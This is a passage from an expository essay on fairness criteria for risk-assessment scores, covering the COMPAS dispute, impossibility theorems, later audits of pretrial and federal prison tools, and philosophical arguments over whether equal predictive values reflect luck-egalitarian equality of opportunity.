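She also calculated how the imbalance could affect penalties. If everyone who scores above the cut-off gets the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average penalties of black and white people who do not reoffend differ by the gap in false positive rates times the penalty range. With a range of 0 to 12 months, the averages are 5.4 months for black people and 2.8 for white people. She then simulated sentences for the Broward defendants using ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants got longer average sentences both among those who reoffended and among those who did not, except for the most serious charges, where there were too few cases to tell. The differences also appeared when sentences rose gradually with the score, so the cut-off did not cause them.

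A longer criminal record does not explain all of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge.

### The same conflict without a cut-off

In the same year, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration of the scores themselves conflicts with balanced errors. Chouldechova's identity does not settle this, because it applies to a yes/no prediction and a calibrated score can have unequal PPVs.

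They replace the error rates with average scores. Let $x$ be the average score of the people who do not have the outcome, and $y$ the average score of those who do. Error balance now means that $x$ is the same in both groups, and so is $y$. Calibration by group means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome, so the average score is the base rate:

$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-p)\,x=p\,(1-y).$$

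If $y$ is 1, then $x$ must be 0, and prediction is perfect. Otherwise $x/(1-y)$ equals $p/(1-p)$, the odds of the outcome, so two groups with the same $x$ and $y$ must have the same odds and the same base rate.

The invented parole score with values of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 illustrates the conflict. It is calibrated for both sexes, and 52% of the men and 43% of the women fail. The average score is 0.73 for men who fail and 0.57 for women who fail. Among those who succeed, the averages are 0.29 for men and 0.32 for women. These averages don't depend on a cut-off, so a board that used the exact scores would face the imbalance too.

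The theorem covers yes/no predictions as a special case, with each prediction labeled by the outcome rate among the people who receive it. It also has an approximate version, which matters because no real score is exactly calibrated. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect.

### What results from 2025 add

Both theorems imply that some imbalance must exist, but neither gives its direction or size. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, derives both for scores that satisfy the condition used in Gaebler and Goel's test of discrimination, which requires that as the score rises, one group's share of the people at each level only rises or only falls. If such a score is test-fair and a higher score means a higher risk, then at every cut-off that splits both groups, the group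 with the higher base rate has the higher selection rate, the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate. At those cut-offs, its PPV is also at least as high as the other group's, and its NPV is no higher.

Camp checked the condition on the COMPAS data and found that it held. The result predicts the direction of every gap in the tables above, including the NPV gap, so the direction of a gap is not by itself evidence that the scores mean different things for black and white people.

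Camp also proved that, for base rates of 51% and 39%, at every such cut-off either the white false negative rate is at least 1.31 times the black one, or the black false positive rate is at least 1.25 times the white one. The actual ratios at ProPublica's cut-off are 1.7 and 1.9. Camp reports that some popular auditing software labels a model fair only if ratios like these lie between 0.8 and 1.25. With these base rates, any test-fair score that met the condition would fail that rule or fall exactly on its limit.

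Camp concludes that error rates measure unfairness poorly, if at all, when groups differ in risk, and supports this with a hypothetical county where the police arrest many more black people for minor offences. If we add 2,050 invented black defendants to the Broward data, all with low scores, and 20% of them reoffend, the black false positive rate drops from 45% to 23%, level with the white rate. Yet the tool is the same and the policing is worse. This is a serious objection to comparing false positive rates alone. But it also applies to the NPV half of conditional use accuracy equality, because the black NPV rises from 65% to 74%, overtaking the white NPV, while the PPV is unchanged.

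Pfohl and colleagues found that whether an ideal model meets each of the two conditions depends on how the data arise and on whether the model uses group membership. Suppose a disease is more common among men, but sick men and women have the same symptoms, as do healthy men and women. A model that uses only symptoms then has equal error rates for the two sexes, but a positive result is more likely to be correct for a man than for a woman. If the model also uses sex, its best predictions satisfy sufficiency, as they always do when group membership is an input, but its error rates differ between the sexes. In the other situations they studied, equal error rates were not guaranteed, whether or not the model used group membership.

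### An error in the data

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in ProPublica's two-year file. The file kept some people who reoffended even though they were screened too late for a full two years of follow-up, which inflated the reoffending rate. Removing everyone screened after a cut-off date lowered the rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

The mistake hardly affects the error rates, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome, and adding more reoffenders of the same kind doesn't change it. Predictive values change because they are calculated across both outcomes. If the overall error rates in ProPublica's count (32% and 37%) stay the same, the formula gives a PPV of 52% with the corrected base rate, down from 61%, and an NPV of 76%, up from 69%. At that PPV, little more than half of the people with scores above 4 reoffended within two years. The correction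 therefore affects ProPublica's argument, which rests on error rates, less than it affects the exact predictive values its critics cited in reply.

### Later audits

By the time of the COMPAS dispute, Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp had already tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people, on records of about 34,000 federal offenders. According to Chouldechova, they initially found that the score was calibrated by race but not by sex. Black offenders scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on average, a smaller gap than the 0.60 for COMPAS in Broward County. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which had developed the tool, and he also co-wrote the three-author reply to ProPublica.

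Courts use the Public Safety Assessment to decide whom to release before trial. It estimates the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) reviews an analysis of its use in Kentucky. Black and white defendants with the same score had similar outcomes, except that black defendants with low scores missed court more often than their scores predicted. COMPAS's low category showed a gap in the same direction. The Kentucky analysis also found that adding race to the inputs would improve the predictions, as expected when a score that ignores race is slightly miscalibrated. The foundation behind the tool chose Kentucky for the analysis, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

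The federal prison system has the most regular audits. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Bureau of Prisons to have a risk assessment system and the Department of Justice to review it every year. The resulting tool, PATTERN, sorts prisoners into four risk levels, from minimum to high, and each review must check whether it is racially and ethnically neutral. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3, noticeably higher than COMPAS's in Broward County.

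The National Institute of Justice, which reviews PATTERN, found that the tool ranked people by risk well within each of five racial and ethnic groups but did not meet test fairness, because the same score did not always mean the same risk across groups. On some of the scales for general reoffending, it overpredicted for black, Hispanic and Asian men and women, who reoffended less often than white people with the same score. On some of the scales for violent reoffending, it underpredicted for black men and women and Native American men, relative to white people.

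So the tool erred in opposite directions for black prisoners depending on the outcome. This is hard to sum up as bias for or against them, so auditors have to state which outcome they used. The U.S. Department of Justice has since said it is considering how PATTERN defines recidivism, which inputs it uses, and whether different modelling would reduce the disparities. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the fourth in the series, extended the checks to people released in the 2019 fiscal year and added information on individual items by race and ethnic group.

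Pfohl and colleagues offer a recent comparison for health, though they tested models they had trained themselves rather than a score in clinical use. They used American census surveys to predict who was enrolled in public health insurance and, separately, who earned more than $50,000. They trained models with and without race and ethnicity, then reweighted the data so that groups had matching distributions of scores. Miscalibration appeared minor on both tasks. But without race as an input, the insurance model departed from sufficiency for nearly every group, and the income model did so for the group labelled "Other". Adding race did not fix the income scores for that group, but training a separate model for each group did. They suspect that the group was too small for a shared model to learn its pattern.

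Many risk tools still do not use group membership as a predictor. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), which uses diabetes risk as its main example, accepts that there can be good reasons to omit it, such as the risk of reinforcing ideas about inherent racial differences. It recommends checking calibration by group even then, so that people who choose such a model know about any miscalibration that results.

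### Small groups and coarse labels

Chance affects the rates that an audit compares. If a tool flags 100 people in each of two groups and about 60% of them reoffend, the gap in PPV has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes roughly 740 flagged people in each group. ProPublica counted 1,064 defendants who were neither black nor white, spread over four categories. Its estimate for Native American defendants with low scores is compatible with their reoffending at anywhere from 0.04 to 2 times the rate of comparable white defendants.

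Checking test fairness takes even more data, because it must hold at each score separately. The 854 white defendants with scores above 4 average about 140 per score, so each rate has a margin of error of around 8 percentage points. "Approximately calibrated" is therefore a fair description of COMPAS, but an audit of this size could miss gaps of a few points at particular scores.

Auditors can reduce these margins by merging scores into bands, but differences within a band can then look like differences in what the score means, or hide them. For this reason, Corbett-Davies and Goel advise caution with calibration tests on banded scores. They also warn that a calibrated score can be inaccurate and can support discriminatory decisions if its makers leave out useful information, deliberately or not.

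### Arrests, spending and missing outcomes

COMPAS's auditors used arrests to measure crime. Chouldechova quotes federal figures showing that police cleared only 46% of reported violent crimes and 19.4% of reported property crimes in 2015. Many people with no recorded reoffence may therefore have reoffended. This would matter less if the police caught the same share of offenders in every group.

Suppose that among people who score 7, the police arrest 30% of each group within two years, so the score passes an audit. If they catch 60% of those who reoffend in one group and 50% in the other, then 50% of the first group and 60% of the second have reoffended. The score is test-fair for arrest but overstates the relative risk of the group that the police watch more closely. More arrest data would only confirm that the arrest rates are equal. An auditor needs outside information about policing,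 such as surveys of victims, or an outcome that depends less on policing.

The same difficulty arises when health spending is used to measure illness. Pfohl and colleagues cite the best-known case, which Obermeyer and others described in *Science* in 2019. A widely used algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for how ill they were. The score was well calibrated for cost but not for illness. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but the black patients were sicker, because the health system spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

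No one can observe whether a detained defendant would have reoffended if released, or whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Whether these missing outcomes undermine an audit depends on how officials chose whom to release. According to Pfohl and colleagues, if the choice depends only on the recorded information and the group, then the best model that uses both will be sufficient in the whole population as well as among those released. This is no longer guaranteed if the choice also depends on the outcome, as it does when a judge notices something that the file doesn't record.

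For example, suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same score, and half of each group would reoffend. A judge who sees them in court detains 25 of the men who would reoffend and releases everyone else. Among those released, 25 of the 75 men (33%) and 50 of the 100 women (50%) reoffend, so the audit makes the score look unfair to men although it is test-fair. If the judge chose differently, an unfair score could look test-fair.

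Officials also act on the scores of people they release, for instance by supervising some more closely, which may change whether those people reoffend. Finding out what effect a tool has requires an experiment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a randomised trial that Philadelphia's probation and parole department ran on a tool built by Berk and others. The tool reduced the burden on parolees without significantly increasing reoffending.

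## The argument that equal predictive values express luck egalitarianism

An audit can show whether a score has equal predictive values in two groups, but not why anyone should want it to. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) offered a moral reason by arguing that conditional use accuracy equality is a special case of equality of opportunity, as luck egalitarians understand it. Their proof, only a few lines long, uses a model from the economist John Roemer. It needs two strong assumptions about what people deserve, and one step drops a central feature of the model.

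### Luck, responsibility and effort

Luck egalitarians object to inequality that comes from luck, but they distinguish between two kinds. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, trace the distinction to two 1981 articles by Ronald Dworkin. Brute luck is luck that a person had no reasonable way to avoid, such as being born into a poor family or without much talent. Option luck is the result of a deliberate gamble whose risk the person could have foreseen and declined. Luck egalitarians think society should even out the effects of brute luck, but that a gambler who loses a bet has no claim to compensation.

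In 1989 Richard Arneson argued for equal opportunity for welfare, and G. A. Cohen asked what egalitarians should equalise, which he called the currency of egalitarian justice. Heidari and colleagues credit both philosophers with proposing ways to separate the factors people are responsible for from those they are not.

Choice and luck are hard to separate. Kuppler and colleagues describe an investor who chose to invest and made a profit, but didn't control whether the company would do well. Her profit is not luck if people are responsible for whatever follows from their choices, but if they are responsible only for what they control, it is luck, and a luck egalitarian would want to correct it.

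Some critics find luck egalitarianism too harsh on people who suffer through their own fault. Others think it misses the point of equality. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) dates the second objection to a 1999 article by Elizabeth Anderson, who thought everyone should have enough to take part in society as an equal.

Roemer wanted a version that a government could apply. In his model, people who share circumstances, such as sex or parents' income, belong to the same type. "Effort" means everything a person is accountable for, whether or not it involves hard work. But circumstances affect effort too. Suppose students from poor families study for 5 hours a week on average and students from rich families study for 10. Comparing their hours directly seems unfair, because many of the poor students may have jobs.

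Roemer measures a person's effort by their rank within their own type. A poor student who studies for 7 hours and a rich student who studies for 12 hours count as making the same effort if each studies longer than 80% of the students of their own type. He reasons that the distribution of effort within a type is a fact about the type, and no single member can be held responsible for it.

Let $c$ be a person's circumstances, $\pi$ their rank within their type (from 0 to 1), and $F^\phi(\cdot\mid c,\pi)$ the distribution of utility among such people under a policy $\phi$. Luck-egalitarian equality of opportunity requires

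$$F^\phi(\cdot\mid c,\pi)=F^\phi(\cdot\mid c',\pi)$$

for every rank and every pair of circumstances. In Roemer's original model, circumstances, effort and policy together settle a person's utility. Heidari and colleagues relaxed this to leave room for chance. Two people with the same rank can therefore end up with very different utilities, as long as both types face the same odds. That is already a weaker demand than removing the effects of brute luck.

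John Rawls held instead that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects whatever their social background. Heidari and colleagues write this condition as $F^\phi(\cdot\mid c,e)=F^\phi(\cdot\mid c',e)$, where $e$ is the absolute level of effort and includes talent. Neither circumstances nor the policy may influence $e$.

Heidari and colleagues show the difference with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and sex as circumstance:

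| | Years of education | Rank within own sex |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | First |
| Anna | 3 | Second |
| Bob | 5 | Second |
| Ben | 7 | First |

On the Rawlsian view, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects, because they have the same education. On the luck-egalitarian view, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, and Anna the same as Bob. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice despite their equal education.

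### From effort to predictions

Heidari and colleagues apply these ideas to predictions by comparing a person's actual utility, $A$, with their effort-based utility, $D$. Actual utility is how well the person fares, and effort-based utility is how well they should fare, given only the things they are accountable for. The difference, $U=A-D$, is their advantage. An employee paid more than her education and experience merit has a positive advantage, and an underpaid one has a negative advantage.

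Some of a predictive model's mistakes help people and others harm them. Equality of opportunity then means that people who are alike in what they are accountable for should have the same prospects of advantage, whichever group they belong to. Heidari and colleagues leave it to experts and the people affected to decide which features people are accountable for, and mention Roemer's suggestion that societies decide this democratically.

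Different choices of $A$ and $D$ produce different fairness criteria:

| Criterion | Actual utility | Effort-based utility | Type of equality of opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | $\hat Y$ | The same for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | $(\hat Y-Y)^2$ | The same for everyone | Rawlsian |
| Error rate balance | $\hat Y$ | $Y$ | Rawlsian |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | $Y$ | $\hat Y$ | Luck-egalitarian |

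The last row can't be Rawlsian, because what a person has earned here depends on the model's prediction, and Rawlsian effort must not depend on the policy. Heidari and colleagues instead use Roemer's model, which lets the policy affect effort.

In their Proposition 4, luck-egalitarian equality of opportunity is equivalent to conditional use accuracy equality when $A=Y$ and $D=\hat Y$. For example, a model might predict whether students will pass an exam, with 1 meaning a pass.

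1. Roemer's condition requires that students at the same rank of $D$ have the same distribution of advantage in every group.
2. Since $D$ equals the prediction, it has only two values. Heidari and colleagues infer that there are only two ranks, one for each prediction. The condition becomes that students with the same prediction have the same distribution of advantage in every group.
3. Advantage is now $Y-\hat Y$. Students whom the model predicts will pass have an advantage of 0 if they pass and −1 if they fail. The distribution is the same in every group exactly when the groups have equal PPVs.
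4. Students whom the model predicts will fail have an advantage of 0 if they fail and 1 if they pass. Here the distribution is the same exactly when the groups have equal NPVs.

The last two steps are simple arithmetic and are correct. The assumptions about $A$ and $D$ need a moral defence, and the inference to two ranks needs closer examination.

Carey and Wu (2022) repeat the proof in *The Fairness Field Guide*, a survey that connects fairness criteria to philosophy and law. They extend it by replacing the yes/no prediction with a score, and conclude that test fairness and calibration by group are also luck-egalitarian.

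### Drivers, students and defendants

Heidari and colleagues admit it may sound odd to treat a prediction as a measure of what someone has earned. They defend the idea with the example of drink-driving. The law punishes drunk drivers for the danger they create, whether or not they crash. Two equally dangerous drivers are equally accountable, because whether either of them hits somebody is mostly luck.

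This is a good example of accountability for a risk rather than a result, but these drivers created the risk by choosing to drink and drive. A model that predicts accidents would probably be more accurate if it also used the drivers' ages, and young people don't deserve a fine for being young. So the example supports holding people accountable for the risks they choose, which may be only a small part of the risk a model predicts.

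It also doesn't support the other assumption, $A=Y$. A drunk driver who avoids a crash can still lose his licence, so how well he fares depends on more than the outcome. A crash also looks like option luck rather than brute luck, because he took a gamble he could have declined, and Dworkin's distinction gives no reason to even out option luck.

Heidari and colleagues designed another example to satisfy both assumptions. An online course ends with a very demanding oral exam. The instructors hold it every month, but students who fail must wait a year before trying again. To help students decide when to take the exam, a model predicts whether they would pass, based on records of how they have worked through the course. The students belong to two racial groups that study in different ways, so students with the same chance of passing can have quite different study records.

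Passing is good for students, failing is bad, and the prediction is assumed to have no value in itself, so $A=Y$. The predictions depend on how students have studied, and it seems plausible to hold students responsible for that, so $D=\hat Y$. A fair model would then have equal predictive values, so students predicted to pass would be equally likely to pass whatever their race.

The trouble is that the prediction has to be useful to the students without affecting how well they fare. Suppose nobody acts on it. A student who passes after a prediction of "fail" has an advantage of 1. If the developers retrain the model and it now predicts that she will pass, her advantage drops to 0, although her life is unchanged. The developers have changed only the standard for what she has earned, which equalises nothing she cares about. If students do act on the predictions, someone wrongly predicted to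 pass can lose a year, and someone wrongly predicted to fail can wait for no reason. The prediction then affects how well students fare, so $A$ is no longer simply $Y$.

The assumptions fit a defendant awaiting trial much less well. Higher values mean better results in this framework, so let $Y=1$ mean that the defendant is not arrested again and $\hat Y=1$ that the tool predicts this. (Swapping the codes makes no difference to conditional use accuracy equality.) Suppose a judge detains a man because the tool predicts another arrest, although he would not have been arrested again. His outcome is 1 and his prediction is 0, so his advantage is 1, the highest possible value. By this measure, the wrongly detained man has done better than he deserved. The 805 black defendants in ProPublica's count for Broward County who scored above 4 and had no new arrest within two years would all count as lucky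 too.

That result comes from setting $A=Y$, which ignores the harm of detention. The assumption that $D=\hat Y$ is also doubtful here. Risk tools commonly use age and past arrests, and some use sex. Nobody chooses their age, and a person's arrest record depends partly on where the police patrol.

Error rate balance instead assumes $A=\hat Y$ and $D=Y$. This gives the wrongly detained man an advantage of −1, which matches his complaint much better.

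### A clash of moral assumptions

When base rates differ across groups, an imperfect tool generally can't have both equal predictive values and equal error rates. Heidari and colleagues read this as a conflict between moral assumptions. Requiring error rate balance means assuming that people with the same outcome are equally deserving, while requiring conditional use accuracy equality means assuming this of people with the same prediction. They argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given situation, so there is rarely a moral reason to want both criteria.

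An example about exam papers supports them. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, adapt it from a 2021 article by Long. A teacher grades 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. Each paper really deserves either an A or a B, but the teacher makes mistakes:

| Students | A papers that got an A | B papers that got an A | A grades that were right | B grades that were right |
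|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 2 of 102 | 1 of 201 | 2 of 3 | 200 of 300 |
| Muslim | 200 of 201 | 100 of 102 | 200 of 300 | 2 of 3 |

Conditional use accuracy equality holds exactly, since two-thirds of each kind of grade are correct in both groups. Yet a Muslim student almost always gets an A, and a Buddhist student almost never does, whatever the quality of the paper. Students benefit from the grade and should earn it by the quality of their papers. Error rate balance rests on these two assumptions, which explain why equal predictive values do not remedy the Buddhist students' disadvantage.

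But the argument allows that both criteria may be wrong in a given dispute. Heidari and colleagues write that usually only one assumption "(if any)" is acceptable. That qualification matters for defendants because error rate balance treats everyone with the same outcome as equally deserving, even though the outcome hasn't happened yet when the judge decides. The recorded outcome is also only an arrest, and Heidari and colleagues warn that recorded outcomes can reflect past injustice.

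### Ranks and labels

The proof depends on treating the two predictions as the only two ranks. Suppose the exam model predicts that 30 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men will pass. Of the students predicted to pass, 24 of the 30 women and 48 of the 60 men pass. Of those predicted to fail, 56 of the 70 women and 32 of the 40 men fail. Every predictive value is 80%, so conditional use accuracy equality holds.

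Suppose we rank the students within each sex by their predictions and settle ties by lot. The lowest 70% of women are predicted to fail, but only the lowest 40% of men are. In the middle of each ranking, then, the woman is predicted to fail and the man is predicted to pass. She has a 20% chance of an advantage of 1, because she may pass, while he has a 20% chance of an advantage of −1. This violates Roemer's condition, which requires their prospects to be the same.

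A student predicted to fail has an advantage of 0 or 1, and a student predicted to pass has an advantage of 0 or −1. Their distributions can match only if both students are certain to have an advantage of 0, so women predicted to fail must always fail and men predicted to pass must always pass. At the top of the ranking both sexes are predicted to pass, and at the bottom both are predicted to fail, so the condition extends this certainty to everyone else. Read literally, it requires perfect prediction whenever selection rates differ.

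If selection rates are the same, this problem disappears, because men and women at any given rank have the same prediction. Roemer's condition is then equivalent to equal predictive values. But groups with the same selection rate, PPV and NPV must also have the same base rate, and therefore the same error rates. So the literal condition always implies error rate balance, either because the groups have the same selection and base rates or because the model makes no mistakes. Luck-egalitarian and Rawlsian fairness conflict only when the condition uses labels instead of ranks.

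Other ways of handling ties don't help. If everyone with the same prediction gets the average rank of their block, the women's ranks are 35% and 85%, and the men's are 20% and 70%. No woman has the same rank as a man, so there is nobody to compare and every model satisfies the condition.

Treating the labels as ranks assumes that a prediction of "pass" reflects the same effort from a woman as from a man, even though twice as many men receive it. That might be true if women chose to work less hard, but Roemer introduced ranks so that nobody would have to assume they did. If the difference arises because women have less time to study, it belongs to their circumstances, and he would factor it out.

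If applicants with at least five years of education get the label "high" and the rest get "low", then Alice, Bob and Ben all get "high". Comparing people by label puts Alice level with Bob, as the Rawlsian view did, whereas comparing them by rank puts her level with Ben and above Bob.

The change also affects the assumption that $D=\hat Y$. Letting a score use group membership, as gender-specific risk tools do, is a reliable way to make it sufficient. But a woman's predicted risk is then lower partly because she is a woman, and being a woman is a circumstance. Comparing women and men with the same predicted risk does not remove this effect, though ranking women only against other women would.

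Heidari and colleagues justify the step only by pointing out that the prediction has two possible values. They call Roemer's condition too stringent for predictions with more than two values, because it would have to hold at a very large number of ranks. But the exam example shows that a problem can arise with only two values. Carey and Wu avoid the question by using the predicted label in their definition of luck-egalitarian opportunity, where Roemer uses rank. This makes the proof valid, but it doesn't give a luck egalitarian a reason to accept the definition.

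The extension to test fairness has the same weakness. Suppose a calibrated score gives the middle-ranked woman a 40% chance of passing and the middle-ranked man a 60% chance. Her advantage is 0.6 if she passes and −0.4 if she fails, while his is 0.4 or −0.6, so the two distributions of advantage can't be equal. Except when predictions are perfect, the literal condition would require men and women to have identical distributions of scores, which test fairness does not require.

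The argument can still apply to ranks if it compares average advantage. The woman's average is $0.4\times0.6-0.6\times0.4=0$, and the man's is also 0. A score that is calibrated by group gives an average advantage of 0 at every rank in every group. But this version is too easy to satisfy. It would accept a score that ignores how anyone has studied and gives all the women their overall pass rate and all the men theirs. It would also accept yes/no predictions with quite different PPVs for men and women, provided that each label stated the correct pass rate for its group, so it loses the link with equal predictive values.

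### Rival readings of luck egalitarianism

Comparing people by rank leads to equal selection rates. By construction, each tenth of the ranking contains a tenth of every group. If men and women at each rank have the same prospects of a benefit, they also have the same prospects on average across all ranks. When the benefit is a favourable decision, such as a job or a loan, the decision maker must therefore select the same share of each group.

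Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) come close to this reading in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*. They apply Roemer's idea to university admissions by ranking applicants against others in the same circumstances and admitting the top candidates of each group. They complain that Roemer's approach gives no guidance on how to choose between the best candidates of different groups, which they call an apples and oranges problem. One solution would be to apply the same cut-off rank to every group, which would produce equal selection rates, but they don't say that every group should get the same share of places.

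This reading is incompatible with conditional use accuracy equality whenever base rates differ, because equal predictive values then require different selection rates. A luck egalitarian who attributes the difference in base rates to unequal circumstances therefore has a reason to oppose the criterion.

Equal selection rates also have a drawback. Khan and colleagues point out that employers need qualified candidates and banks need customers who will repay, whatever these people might have achieved in better circumstances. They also doubt that anyone can separate effort from circumstance. A child of circus performers may become an excellent acrobat through hard work, but her family taught her, and they taught her more because she worked hard.

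They interpret test fairness very differently from Heidari and colleagues. They classify the demand that a test be equally accurate for different groups under formal equality of opportunity, the ideal that the best-qualified candidate should get the position. Formal equality does not correct for the upbringing that made some candidates better qualified. They say the SAT, for example, overestimates the college potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and underestimates that of others. They therefore interpret the impossibility results as a conflict between rewarding the qualifications people already have and giving them chances to develop new ones.

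Almost the same criterion thus expresses luck egalitarianism in one paper and a much less demanding ideal in another. Khan and colleagues' classification seems closer to the criterion's history. A school test could satisfy Cleary's 1966 version even if the groups' scores differed only because some children had gone to worse schools.

Kuppler and colleagues reject equality of opportunity altogether as a rule for distributing errors. They argue that people may deserve or need different amounts of money or help, but nobody deserves a higher chance of a mistaken prediction, so everyone should have the same chance of one. Equal predictive values don't achieve this, because predictions of "yes" can be right more often than predictions of "no". The objection is reasonable if all mistakes are equally bad. Heidari and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt that they are. They pointed out that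 equal accuracy treats an employee with an undeservedly high salary the same way as one with an undeservedly low salary.

For predictions that can take many values, Heidari and colleagues propose a measure that drops both equal predictive values and comparisons at each rank. Following Roemer, they average each group's utility over all its ranks and seek the model that maximizes the worst-off group's average, subject to a limit on error. Because they average over ranks, they no longer need to know anyone's effort.

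They tried this on data about violent crime in 1,994 American communities. Their method gave the disadvantaged group much higher average utility than an existing fairness method for numerical predictions. But they invented the utility functions for the illustration, so the experiment shows how much the moral assumptions can matter but can't show which ones are right.

Raising the worst-off group also avoids the objection that one can achieve strict equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Equalising predictive values in the parole example faces this objection, because it makes the men's predictions less accurate without improving the women's.

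### Replacing luck with any justification

Two of the 2018 paper's authors later revised the argument with the philosopher Anders Herlitz. Loi and colleagues replace effort with a "justifier", $J$, which is whatever makes unequal benefits acceptable in the case at hand. It might be need, contribution or responsibility. Their principle, fair equality of chances, requires people with the same justifier to have the same expected benefit, $U$, in every socially important group:

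$$E(U\mid J=j,\,G=g)=E(U\mid J=j,\,G=g'),$$

where $G$ is the group. Luck can still make a difference to individuals. If innocent people born on odd dates were acquitted slightly more often than those born on even dates, some outcomes would be unjust, but the courts would not be unfair in this sense, because birth dates have little social importance. The principle forbids only luck that favours one social group over another.

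The principle gives conditional use accuracy equality when $J=\hat Y$ and $U=Y$, and error rate balance when $J=Y$ and $U=\hat Y$. Loi and colleagues compare people by the value of the justifier, which avoids the problem with ranks. But conditional use accuracy equality also loses its special connection with luck egalitarianism. Both criteria follow from a principle based on a formal version of Rawlsian opportunity, and responsibility is only one of many possible justifiers. In a footnote, Loi and colleagues describe the earlier approach as limited because it allowed only accountability to justify inequality.

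The revision also makes it easier to see how unusual a case must be to support equal predictive values. The main example is a company that lets amateurs race Formula 1 cars. After watching each client drive alone for ten hours, the company predicts the risk of a fatal crash and recommends racing or staying out. Suppose that clients who are advised to race deserve to survive, while those who race despite a warning have no such claim. The recommendation is then the justifier and survival is the benefit, so clients with the same recommendation should be equally likely to survive, whatever their group.

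Loi and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued that people who ignore an adequate warning can lose their claim against those who gave it. They admit they chose this theory of justice to fit the example. The theory gives no weight to the pleasure of racing or to injuries that are not fatal. They also accept that there may be no valid theory of justice that supports the criterion in any real situation, although they expect there are some.

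In the example for error rate balance, a city gives families money to keep their children in school. The money is the benefit, and the justifier is that the child would otherwise drop out. Children who would otherwise drop out should then be equally likely to get the money, whatever their race. This example is much more ordinary than the one about the racing company.

The principle gives little support to equal predictive values in bail decisions. Detention is the harm, so the benefit depends on the decision rather than the outcome. If detention is justified by whether the defendant would reoffend, the principle requires error rate balance. If it is justified by the defendant's true risk, people with the same true risk should be detained equally often in every group. A single cut-off applied to true risks would achieve this, but the algorithms that equalise predictive values usually would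 not.

Insurance is a more promising case. Loi and colleagues cite Loi and Baumann (2023), who argue that people who pay the same premium should have equal expected claims regardless of their group. The premium is the justifier, because people who pay more deserve more from the insurer, and the benefit is the insurer's payout. Both assumptions are fairly natural, and the criterion applies to the whole range of premiums rather than to a yes/no prediction. But customers deserve the payout because of what they have paid, and they would deserve it just as much if their risks were entirely a matter of luck.

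## Other moral arguments for and against the criterion

The most common defence of the criterion is about evidence and, like the insurance case, does not appeal to luck. If a score is test-fair, a parole officer has no reason to discount it for one sex, and two prisoners with equal evidence against them get equal treatment.

### Scores that mean the same for everyone

Kleinberg and colleagues used a version of this argument, and Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, collects several more. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman worries that if a high score means something different for black and white people, a judge can't know how much to trust it. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, puts the point in terms of evidential value, saying that a score should support the same conclusion about a person whatever their group. He describes equal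 PPV and equal NPV as the same idea applied to yes/no predictions.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, adds an argument about how officials treat people. Anyone who decides under uncertainty risks two kinds of mistake, and their choice of cut-off reflects how serious they think each kind is. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% chance of a new arrest for white defendants but 60% for black defendants, and a judge who doesn't know this detains everyone who scores 8 or more. At a score of 8, a black defendant has a 40% chance of being detained needlessly and a white defendant 20%. The effect is the same as if the judge had used calibrated scores and openly detained black defendants from 6 upwards and white defendants from 8, which would treat the needless detention of a black person as less serious.

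The argument holds for any base rates, but it assumes that mistakes do equal harm in both groups. Long thinks there are many reasons to believe that detention is worse for black defendants and their communities. If so, different cut-offs may be fair, and a miscalibrated score could produce them by accident.

### People who belong to many groups

Hu thinks that talking about what a score means obscures a mistake. In her example, everyone has a score of 8. The table below lists eight equal-sized groups and the share of each with the outcome.

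| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Among people who score an 8, the rate is 80% for each race and age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Suppose Emily, a white woman of 20, scores an 8. Her chance is 80% if we classify her by race or by age, 67.5% if we classify her by sex, and 70% if we use all three facts. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and we need some way to decide which rate applies.

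Hu argues that calibration by race settles what Emily's score means only if race is the right group for her, and that defenders of calibration assume this without argument. Race would also have to be the right group for everyone else with a score. Anyone with a general method for finding the right group could look up that group's rate directly and would not need calibration. Calibrating on more groups helps only up to a point, because the people an imperfect tool gets wrong form a group for which it is miscalibrated.

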